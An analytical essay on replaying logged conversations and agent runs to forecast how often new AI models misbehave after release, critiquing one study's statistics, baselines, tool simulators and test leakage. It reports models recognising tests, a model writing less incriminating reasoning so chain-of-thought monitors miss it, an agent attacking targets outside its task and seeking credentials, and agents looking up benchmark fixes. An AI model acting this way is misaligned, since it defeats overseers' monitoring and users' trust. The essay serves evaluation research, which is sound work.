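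Vaccaro (2026) points out in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that experiments on AI agents are unusually cheap and easy to scale. A team can therefore rerun a simulation many times, so readers need to know which run the team committed to and when.

The first forecasts date from March 6, 2026. The team revised them on April 20, before seeing the outcomes, but kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. After opening the outcomes on April 21, the team found two errors in the baseline figures. An appendix to the paper gives the results for all three versions.

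| Version | Categories won against the previous model's rates | p | Categories won against Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed March 6 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.135 |
| Filed April 20 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The primary hypothesis failed in every version. The March forecasts, which are the closest to real pre-release forecasts, did not clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts convincingly, but the corrections removed most of the evidence for this.

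One error was a typo in the registration, which gave the GPT-5.2 rate for Fabricated Facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. This made the previous-rate baseline look much worse than it was. Correcting the rate moves the average score difference from −7.8 to +3.2 per 100,000 responses, which favours the baseline instead of the simulation. This correction accounts for the whole change between the April and final results.

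The other error was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into estimated rates. Fixing it strengthened that baseline and cut the simulation's wins from eight categories to six. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was, and the team deserves credit for finding them and publishing the results from before and after the fixes.

Williams and colleagues do not call the final p-value of 0.047 confirmatory, although it is below the usual 0.05 threshold. A confirmatory test needs an analysis fixed before the team sees the outcomes, and the team changed the inputs afterwards. Even an honest search for errors can depend on the results, because people tend to look harder when a number surprises them and stop when it looks right. The p-value is also close to the threshold, since it corresponds to 24 of the 512 sign combinations and 26 would have put it above 0.05. The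 result would not have been significant if the team had split the 5% error rate between the two baseline comparisons.

Much of the simulation's remaining lead over Challenging Prompts comes from two categories in which GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts. For these categories, the fitted line predicted 0.1 cases of Extremism and 0.7 of Non-Violent Wrongdoing per 100,000 responses. The measured rates were 4.6 and 11.4. The two categories supply nearly 60% of the simulation's total lead. Without them, the average still favours the simulation, but the same sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.19. Dropping categories after the fact proves nothing by itself, but it shows how much the result depends on categories with no test failures.

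The Challenging Prompts scores are also unstable. OpenAI's March card gives GPT-5.1 an unsafe rate of 16.3% for non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, gives the same model a rate of 1.0%. The company warns that such values can change between cards, and that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. Forecasting error rates in average traffic better than these scores do is therefore a fairly easy test to pass.

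### The release date

Williams and colleagues write that they filed the March 6 forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but the other dates point to a release on March 5. OpenAI published the system card that day. Measurement was to start seven days after deployment, and the paper's sample of real traffic starts on March 12. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the model was "rolling out over the course of the day in ChatGPT", according to *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

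Time zones might explain the discrepancy, since March 6 in universal time began at 4 p.m. on March 5 in California. Only the exact time on the registry's stamp could show whether the filing came before or after the launch. The order makes little difference to the blinding, because the measurement period was still about six days away. But the March 6 date can't show that the team committed to its forecasts before OpenAI decided to release the model.

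The system card is better evidence of what OpenAI expected on release day, because it contains forecasts for the eleven categories of disallowed content. Compared with the GPT-5.2 rates in the same card, the forecasts imply that rates would fall in eight categories and rise in three. The paper later reports rises in eight categories and falls in three, and the forecasts had the right direction for only four of the eleven. For Hate, the card shows a fall from 27.1 to 20.1 per 100,000, while the paper shows a rise from 17.9 to 39.0.

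This comparison is rough because the two documents give different rates for GPT-5.2, probably because the samples or the grading differed. OpenAI also used the forecasts mainly to look for large regressions, and concluded that very significant increases were unlikely. According to the paper, the rates for Hate, Extremism and Emotional Reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the model) all more than doubled, though each stayed below 40 per 100,000. The card doesn't define "very significant" numerically, so we can't tell whether these increases qualify.

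### How close were the rates?

OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.5 in its announcement of the method, and the paper adds a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured rates on a logarithmic scale, across all 60 pairs. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation did only slightly better than a baseline that reused GPT-5.2's rates. The median error factor was 1.47 for the simulation and 1.53 for the baseline, and the correlations were 0.88 and 0.87.

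The correlation is high for both because the categories differ so much in frequency. GPT-5.4's measured rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000. Any method that predicts fabricated facts will be common and extremism rare will produce a strong correlation, even if it uses no information about the new model.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking. It predicted a fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 responses, this is the difference between about 12 predicted cases and nearly 250 actual ones. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was almost solved when it was getting worse. Assuming the rate would stay at 11.0 would also have underestimated it, but by a factor of 3.2 instead of 21.

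Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay and the real product, which they consider fixable. The results give this argument some support. Without calculator hacking, the geometric mean of the error factors is 1.53 for the simulation and 1.75 for the old rates. But the team learned to distrust the forecast for that category only by measuring the outcome. Until developers can identify such failures beforehand, a typical error factor of 1.5 is little help in judging how far to trust any particular forecast.

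Yet the team's retrospective audit found this same behaviour in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1. A replay can apparently be realistic enough to reveal a behaviour and still give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is.

### Did it predict the direction of change?

In the paper's most quoted result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a category's measured rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. These 13 are the comparisons in which the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. The paper lists all 27 comparisons, which cover nine categories of disallowed content across three releases. The table shows how the result depends on which comparisons are counted.

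| Comparisons counted | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 with a change of at least 1.5-fold | 12 | 7 |
| The same, without the three for Extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| The 14 with a smaller change | 8 | 9 |
| The nine for GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7 |

The three Extremism comparisons matter because no model had failed any of the Challenging Prompts in that category. The baseline therefore predicted no change each time, and the paper counts each tie as wrong. This scoring is fair in that a test with no failures gives no warning. But the lack of failures is a defect of one small prompt set, and it may not last, since GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the prompts in the same category. Without Extremism, the two methods differ on only two of the ten large changes, both in Violent Wrongdoing.

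For small changes, both methods did about as well as chance, which isn't surprising because some of those changes were tiny. The rate of violence, for example, rose from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

A more serious problem is that nobody knows before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Selecting categories by outcome also biases the comparison against using the previous model's rates as the forecast, because that forecast is then wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every selected category. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes but only 3 of the 9 with small ones. The result for large changes is relevant because developers most want to know about those. But for a developer who has to choose one method for all 20 categories before release, the relevant result is the combined one, in which the simulation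 was closer in 11 of 20.

In 12 of the paper's 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted that the rate would change at least 1.5-fold, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. This is encouraging, although eight of the 12 come from the retrospective forecasts. Each comparison sets one simulated rate against another, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

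Comparing a simulated rate with the previous model's real rate is riskier. The forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by at least 1.5-fold in eight of the 20 categories, and it got the direction of change right in only five of those eight. In the other three, Harassment, Fabricated Facts and Calculator Hacking, the simulation predicted a fall but the real rate rose, which would have falsely reassured a developer.

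### How others described the results

As the result spread, accounts of it left out some of its conditions. In a forum version of the announcement, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to "our GPT-5.4 study", although the 13 comparisons come from three releases and only four of them are from GPT-5.4. The Decoder reported that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time", without mentioning that the figure covers only large changes.

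OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, which is true of both filings. But the results in its announcement come from the corrected analysis of the April forecasts. Those forecasts were not the first, and the analysis was not blind. The announcement also compares the simulation with its baselines mainly on the categories that changed a lot, and omits that the primary hypothesis failed. The paper's account is much more careful. It describes the forecasts as outcome-blinded and states in the main text that they did not beat the previous rates.

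### Later forecasts

OpenAI continued to publish forecasts. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it predicted that about 56 responses per 100,000 would break its harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates. It also suspected that the software removing personal details from conversations was causing false alarms for Fabricated Facts.

OpenAI's next card, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), did not include the promised comparison with real use. The company explained that it had changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the April forecasts, so it could not validate the forecasts fairly. This undermines the method's main attraction, which is that anyone can check the forecast later. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the old graders and sampling code and run it on the new traffic,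 even if the company has a better version by then.

The July card contains new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. OpenAI predicted about the same overall rate of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer harmful responses about mental health. OpenAI now compares one simulation with another, which should remove some of the bias the two share. It tested each category for a change at the 10% level without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change significantly by chance.

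The harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both with the new procedure, so most of the drop must come from the change in measurement. A reader who compared the two cards directly would infer a large safety improvement that probably never happened. OpenAI said it would prioritize making its forecasts checkable in future cards.

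## How to measure whether replayed conversations match real use

A replay is meant to estimate what a new model would have done if it had been answering last month's users. No record of this exists, because a different model served those users. A developer could find out by giving the new model to a random share of users, but that exposes people to a model whose safety is still in question.

Comparing two models on their ordinary traffic is easier than replaying conversations, but it can mislead. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the problem with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive procedure in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall only because doctors used it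 mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat. Similarly, a new model could look safer than the old one because its users made easier requests. Replaying both models on the same prefixes removes that difference but introduces other errors.

### Replaying logged choices

Web companies worked on this problem long before chatbots. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) wanted to know how many clicks a new rule for choosing the main story on Yahoo's front page would get. Yahoo's log recorded whether each visitor clicked on the story they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one.

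Their solution needs a log from a period when the site chose stories at random. For each visit in the log, the evaluator checks which story the new rule would have shown. If the visitor saw that story, the evaluator keeps the visit and the record of whether the visitor clicked, and otherwise discards it. With 20 stories, every visit has a one in 20 chance of being kept, whoever the visitor was, so the kept visits are a fair sample. If editors had picked the stories instead, and shown football to football fans, the kept visits would not be representative.

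Li and colleagues tested the method on about 40 million events from ten days in November 2009. Its estimates were very close to the click rates of a rule serving other visitors live over the same days, both for individual articles and for each day as a whole.

Visitors in the live group often saw the same story several times, which probably made them less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random group usually saw a different story each time. This violated the method's assumption that visits are independent, so Li and colleagues counted consecutive views of the same story as one visit.

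Discarding visits causes another problem if the new rule learns as it goes. A news story stays active for a few hours to two days, and in a replay the rule gets only a twentieth of the feedback it would have had in that time. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this time acceleration and suggests that this bias is the most likely reason an algorithm that ignored all information about the reader won a competition scored by replay on Yahoo data.

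Matching can't work for conversations, because a new model will almost never write exactly the answer in the log. But in a safety replay, the developer can generate both the new answer and a grader's label for it, whereas the missing outcome in Yahoo's news log was a click, which only the visitor could supply.

### When the user would have reacted

Bottou and colleagues say that, in general, replaying data is valid only if the evaluator knows how every step works between what changes and what is measured. An image classifier meets this condition because both the classifier and the error count are programs, so the evaluator can run a new classifier on old images and count its errors.

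For a single answer in a conversation without tools, the developer can rerun every step of the measurement by giving the prefix to the model and the model's answer to the grader. If the model searches the web, the measurement also depends on that day's search results, which the developer may not be able to recover. If the measurement depends on what the user wrote next, the developer would also need to know how that person would respond to a different answer, and Bottou and colleagues point out that we don't have a sufficient description of how users behave.

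They work around this by asking instead how a system would have performed with a different model "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". This assumes that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect the others, which they call an isolation assumption. They warn that the assumption is only true up to a point, and say evaluators should state it openly and keep checking it with other measurements.

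The assumption soon fails in conversations. Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account. The old model refuses, and the user writes back claiming to own the account. A replay that samples a reply to this second message gives the candidate model a conversation containing a refusal it might never have written. If the candidate had helped at once, the user would not have sent that message or the ones after it. The log also lacks any conversation that only the candidate's replies would have led to.

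*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes the same effect in a training set-up that starts from real first messages. Once a different assistant replies, the new conversation diverges from the recorded one and may have a different number of turns.

One response is to simulate the user as well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, criticise tests with scripted or replayed user messages because they fix the conversation before the tested model responds. In one of their 490 scenarios, a beginner's stock-tracking spreadsheet gradually grows to include barcode scanning, live updates across several sites and demand forecasting. The simulated user reacts to each of the model's answers, then asks for a plan to build it all within a couple of months. The model passes only if it recognises that the project has outgrown the plan.

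But then the evaluator has to trust the simulated user. Chen and colleagues found that a language model allowed to choose the user's actions freely could drift away from the scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time, so they used fixed rules to decide what the user does next and a language model only to word it. Such scenarios can test whether a model copes with a changing request, but they can't show how often real users change their requests.

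Reweighting is another option, and it needs no model of the user because the log already contains real reactions. Bottou and colleagues tried it on Microsoft's Bing search engine. For five weeks, they randomly varied the minimum score that an advertisement needed for a prominent position. To estimate the effect of lower minimums, they gave more weight to the pages that had received low ones. Their estimates closely matched the results on separate traffic where the minimums were about 18% lower.

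The weight of each page is its probability under the new system divided by its probability under the old one, so the method works only if the two systems often do the same things, and language models rarely do. Suppose an answer is 500 tokens (word fragments) long and the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to write each token. The answer's weight would be 1.05^500, or about 40 billion, and a single conversation could outweigh all the others.

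Williams and colleagues chose the simplest option, replaying one answer and stopping. They found that extra turns didn't improve the forecasts, which is reassuring for the rates they measured. But their grader labels only a single response, so this finding provides little evidence about harm that builds up over a long conversation.

### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users' conversations have changed since the log was made. Williams and colleagues separate these causes by comparing three rates for the same model. Any developer with a deployed model could use this method, not only OpenAI.

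| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on its own prefixes against its real record | The set-up | Error from the replay environment |
| Replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes against replay on its own | The prefixes | Error from using old conversations |
| Replay on GPT-5.2's prefixes against its real record | Both | The full forecast error |

The first row is the same-model replay. If the ratios keep their direction, the ratio for the full error is the product of the other two, so the errors can cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, a same-model replay gives 10, and a replay on old prefixes gives 20. The forecast matches the real rate only because the set-up halved the rate and the old prefixes doubled it. Next time, two errors of these sizes could both raise or both lower the rate, making the forecast wrong by a factor of four. An accurate forecast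 is therefore weak evidence that the replay matches real use unless the developer also publishes the same-model replay.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the replay set-up. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect set-up, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so the set-up must account for at least an eightfold error in that category. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the replays ran on different sampling software from the real product, and say they have since fixed this.

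OpenAI calls this good news because it expects improving the set-up to be easier than protecting against changes in what users ask. That seems right, but the 2.5-fold figure comes from one change between two fairly similar models. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method would still work after a large jump in what a model can do. For example, if a new model could manage someone's bank account, old conversations would contain few requests to do so.

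Comparing prefixes also mixes two effects, because GPT-5.2's conversations differ from GPT-5.4's in both the users' requests and the model's earlier answers. A developer could separate these effects by repeating the comparison on opening messages only, before any model has answered. Any difference there would have to come from the requests or from chance.

Same-model replay of the candidate is possible only after release. Before then, the developer can run it on the previous model and look for categories where the set-up is unreliable. An appendix to the paper lists simulated rates for older models that appear to come from same-model replays. For harassment, these rates were consistently too low, at 27.5 per 100,000 against a real rate of 32.0 for GPT-5, 34.2 against 70.4 for GPT-5.1, and 37.6 against 56.0 for GPT-5.2. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was also too low, at 36.5 against 63.4.

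One could correct each forecast by scaling it by the previous model's error. For harassment, that would have raised the GPT-5.4 forecast to 54.4 and cut the error factor from 1.7 to 1.2. But across the nine categories in that appendix, the correction helps in four, hurts in four and leaves one unchanged. It lowers the geometric mean of the error factors only from 1.48 to 1.39, and this calculation uses outcomes that are already known. The previous model's error is more useful as a warning about particular categories than as a general correction.

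To distinguish a 1.5-fold gap from chance, the check also needs roughly 40 cases in one sample and 60 in the other. With 200,000 responses in each, the behaviour must occur at a rate of at least 20 per 100,000, and half of the 20 categories had lower real rates for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Between these two rates, a replay can produce a forecast, but a same-model replay of this size can't show whether the set-up distorts it by a factor of 1.5.

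### Variation within one deployment

The real rate varies from week to week even while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared this variation within each deployment with the change from one model's deployment to the next. For the typical category, the weekly variation was larger. The change between models was larger only for the most variable categories, those above the 75th percentile.

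The choice of weeks from which to sample conversations can matter as much as the choice of model. The GPT-5.2 prefixes came from December 11 to January 31, which includes the Christmas holidays, and the GPT-5.4 measurements came from March 12 to 26. Students, for example, may well have used ChatGPT differently in the two periods. Williams and colleagues used a long window to smooth out such seasonal effects, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better.

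This evidence has two weaknesses. Some of the weekly variation may reflect changes to the product rather than changes in users' requests, because OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) and made other adjustments while the models were in use. Some must also be chance. If the 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations were spread evenly over the period, each week had about 27,000, and a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear fewer than three times a week on average.

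Replays could resolve the first problem. If a developer runs one model with one system prompt on every week's prefixes, changes to the product can't cause any of the remaining variation. Running the old and new system prompts on the same week's prefixes would then isolate the prompt's effect. The developer needs a dated record of every change to do this. Without one, even a same-model replay is hard to interpret, because its system prompt may have been in use for only part of the period.

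### Does the model recognise a replay as a test?

Researchers can also check fidelity by measuring evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. OpenAI reports on its alignment research blog that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They ran the classification test described earlier, using a separate copy of the model. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might oversee or grade the model.

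| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replays are much closer to real use than the conventional tests are. The separate copy seems to have identified the tests mostly from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replayed conversations rarely contain such clues because they start with real users' messages.

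A perfect replay would produce the same rates as real traffic, apart from chance. These replays are good but not perfect. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap much above 0.1 percentage points in the first row, and the actual gap is 0.26. The other two gaps are also too large to be chance if the conversations are independent. All three rates are lower in the replay, so there is no sign that replays look more like tests than real use does, but some difference in the set-up is affecting the results.

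Even if a model mentioned being in an evaluation equally often in replayed and real conversations, that would not prove that the replay is faithful. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of such mentions in its reasoning was 2.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 2.2, an error factor of only 1.2. In the same replay, the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. A browser tool that works slightly differently can change how often a model misuses it without making the conversation look any more like a test.

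Overall rates can also hide a difference in the few conversations where the model would misbehave. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 judged about 5,000 in every 100,000 replayed conversations to be evaluations, while a typical misbehaviour occurs in perhaps 10. If the model recognised the replay in those 10 and behaved well, the forecast would miss the misbehaviour, but the awareness rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. A stricter test would show a judge the real and replayed answers to the same prefix and ask which is real.

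Two of the three measures also depend on the model writing down what it has noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low rate of stated awareness is therefore weaker evidence about a model like Astra than it was about GPT-5.2.

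### What the sample leaves out

A replay can accurately reproduce its sample and still misrepresent real use of the product. Each exclusion in the study by Williams and colleagues limits the claim differently.

| Left out | Why it could matter | What the rates don't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Users who opted out of data use, and temporary chats | People may choose privacy because the subject is sensitive | All ChatGPT users |
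| Business customers and employees | Work tasks differ from personal ones, and a false claim of finished work may cost more | Use in companies |
| API traffic | Other companies write their own instructions and build their own products | Apps built on the model |
| Conversations with attached files | A model can misreport a document only if it has one | Work on documents and images |
| Everything after the replayed answer | Users push back, rephrase or grow dependent | Harm that builds up over several turns |

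Coding agents were also outside the main sample, and Williams and colleagues studied them separately with simulated tools.

The effect on the overall rate depends on how much traffic is missing and how different it is. Suppose the sample covers 60% of conversations and has a rate of 10 per 100,000. If the rate in the other 40% is three times as high, the true overall rate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 per 100,000. Readers couldn't tell this from the replay alone, but if the developer published the excluded share, they could at least work out how high the overall rate could plausibly be.

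Checking the forecast after release doesn't help either, because the measurement of real traffic uses the same filters and also grades one response at a time. The two can agree perfectly even if neither covers the users or turns where most of the harm occurs. OpenAI excluded attachments because of technical limitations in the processing software, which it could presumably overcome. Opted-out users are harder to include, because the company has promised not to use their conversations this way. At most, it could compare groups that differ in other respects, or ask for volunteers, who may not be typical of people who value their privacy.

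## Replaying agents when the original environment is gone

An agent's work depends on files, running programs, other people's servers and the permissions it had at the time, so a developer can't replay it from the transcript alone. Suppose an engineer asked an agent in March to clear old data from a company's cloud storage. By September, colleagues have renamed the folders, moved half the data and revoked the agent's access. A new model given the same request would then face a different task.

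An agent's actions also change what it sees later. If an agent deletes a file at step 10, a faithful replay has to return an error when the agent tries to open that file at step 60. Williams and colleagues write that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change something outside the conversation, so small errors accumulate. If each response in a replay had a 1% chance of containing a significant error, about 87% of runs with 200 tool calls would contain at least one.

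Letting the new model work on the real systems would avoid this problem but defeat the purpose of the test, which is to find out how often an unreleased model does something harmful, such as destroying data, without putting real data at risk.

### A language model in place of the tools

Williams and colleagues use a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the responses the real tools would have given. They tested it on about 120,000 runs that OpenAI employees made with Codex, the company's coding agent. As in the chat replays, a newer model took over after the user's last message. When it called a tool, for example to list the files in a folder, the simulator wrote the response.

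A simulator that knows nothing about the original environment has to invent these answers, so the researchers gave it four aids:

- The record of the original run. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same response, and it can adapt that response for a similar call. It can also reproduce a network failure from that day, which matters because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
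- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files not yet saved to the project's history. The simulator can run many commands on this copy and report the real output.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, which shows what a given tool usually returns.
- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

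To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge two continuations of the same conversation in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected for a perfect imitation. Each aid tested separately seemed to help, and the benefits seemed to add up.

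If we assume that the judge recognises the real run in a share d of the pairs and guesses in the rest, the simulated run wins (1 − d)/2 of the time. A win rate of 11.6% then means that the judge recognised the real run in about 77% of the pairs, and 49.5% means that it did so in only 1%. The 11.6% figure is also useful because it rules out a judge that guesses every time.

The 49.5% is still weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers used agents to improve the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, alternating between the two. Improving the judge was sensible, since a simulator can easily beat a judge that never improves. But the tuning also fitted the two to each other, and the paper doesn't describe a final measurement on separate runs that weren't used for tuning.

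The simulator and the judge were also both GPT-5.4. If that model is wrong about what a database's error message looks like, the simulator will write the wrong message and the judge will accept it as real. A more direct test would be to take recorded tool calls, hide the real responses and the original run from the simulator, and count how often its responses match the real ones in the details that matter. Unlike a single win rate, this would also show which tools the simulator imitates badly.

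A newer judge was better at detecting simulated runs. OpenAI first reported the simulator in its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, when GPT-5.4 was the judge and the simulated runs won 47.5% of the time. In the July card for GPT-5.6, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, they won 42% of the time. On the same assumption as before, that judge detected about 16% of the simulations. The models being replayed had also changed, so the stronger judge may not fully explain the drop, but it is what one would expect if the earlier score came partly from blind spots that the simulator and judge shared.

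### Do the simulated rates match real ones?

A run can look realistic and still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, as happened with the forecast for calculator hacking in ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a same-model replay, in which GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding work. They report that the rates in each category were similar to those in the real traffic. This is better evidence than the judge's verdict because it tests the rate of misbehaviour, which is what the developer wants to know.

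But it covers common misbehaviour much better than severe misbehaviour. OpenAI grades severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 means an action that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a simulated level-3 rate of 0.01%. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 cases, enough to detect only a large error in the simulation.

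In one comparison with later use, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take level-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports increases "of similar magnitude" in real internal traffic. That is encouraging because the replay correctly predicted an unwelcome result. But OpenAI gives no numbers for the real increase. Some of the replayed conversations also came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't show that a developer could have made the same forecast from the old model's traffic alone.

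The researchers drew the 120,000 runs uniformly, but only from those for which they had the full state of the code. That state is easy to save for work on a single project but harder to save for work spread over several remote machines and services, where an agent probably has more chances to do serious damage. The replays may therefore leave out the most dangerous work, and adding more runs wouldn't fix that. To show how much this matters, a developer could run its monitor on all the original traffic and compare the flag rate in the runs it could rebuild with the rate in those it couldn't.

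### The simulation for GPT-6 Astra

The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports the largest published replay of this kind with matched results for two models. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the last request in each. A monitor then rated the results.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged at severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
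| Runs flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs whose reasoning mentions being in an evaluation | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra received 53% fewer severe flags than the other model. If the flags are independent, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is more trustworthy than either model's rate alone because both models had the same tasks and the same simulator. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

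The last row of the table is a problem for this reading. In the original traffic, 0.76% of runs mentioned being in an evaluation, and Astra mentioned this about 13 times as often in the replay. In the chat replays, by contrast, such rates were close to those in real use. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, some of Astra's improvement may not carry over to real work.

OpenAI responds that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags on the tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation. This is the better of its two arguments, although it can't rule out suspicions that Astra didn't write down. OpenAI also points out that the 0.76% isn't directly comparable because several models produced the original traffic. It considers the judge's verdict more informative. The simulated Astra runs won 42.6% of the judge's comparisons.

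But the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is less capable than Astra and might miss faults in the simulation that Astra would notice. The win rate also has the weakness that OpenAI sees in the awareness figure, because the judge compared Astra's runs with originals that other models had produced. OpenAI could settle part of this by comparing the awareness rate in Sol's original runs with the rate in Sol's replays of the same tasks. If the rate were several times higher in the replays, the simulated environment would be the likely cause.

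The monitor could also have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, because it relies on the model's chain of thought and Astra is less likely to write down incriminating reasoning. To explain the whole difference, the monitor would have to catch Astra's severe actions slightly less than half as often as Sol's. That seems like a large gap, and OpenAI says its tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning. A smaller gap could still explain part of the 53%. Running an actions-only monitor on both sets of runs would be an easy way to check.

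Suspecting a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. The same card describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which language models simulated every tool and Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the tests overstate the danger. But in earlier real incidents, other companies' models wrongly concluded that parts of their environment were simulated and then overstepped. A poor simulation can therefore make the measured rate of misbehaviour too high or too low, and the institute says it doesn't yet know how much the suspicion influenced Astra.

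### When the future leaks into the past

A rebuilt environment can also include information from after the original event, which lets the model use knowledge that nobody had at the time. The best measurements of these leaks come from coding and forecasting tests, where they raise the score.

SWE-bench is a family of coding tests built from real bugs in public software projects. The model gets the project as it was before the repair and has to fix the bug. But some versions of the test environment still contained the project's later history, including the repair. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain had a model audit 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one of these tests, SWE-bench Pro. The agent found the repair on the public web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's later history in 9%.

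Jain then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so a leak that hardly affects one model's score can badly distort its successor's. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their environments, but Cursor was using copies made before that fix.

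The share of runs with a leak can be much larger than the leak's effect on the score. The audit found that Opus 4.8 had looked up the repair in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. When it could no longer look up repairs, its score fell by only 14 points. If the restrictions didn't affect the other tasks, the model could solve about three-quarters of the bugs it had looked up without that help. A developer who finds a leak should close it and run the test again, because discarding every affected run would overcorrect.

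Forecasting researchers face the same problem in backtests, where they ask a language model to predict past events using only what was known on some earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak into a backtest. The simplest is through the choice of questions. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the date of the test can therefore deduce that the answer is no. In one published data set, at least 3.8% of questions were about events that had resolved early, so a model could answer them without forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

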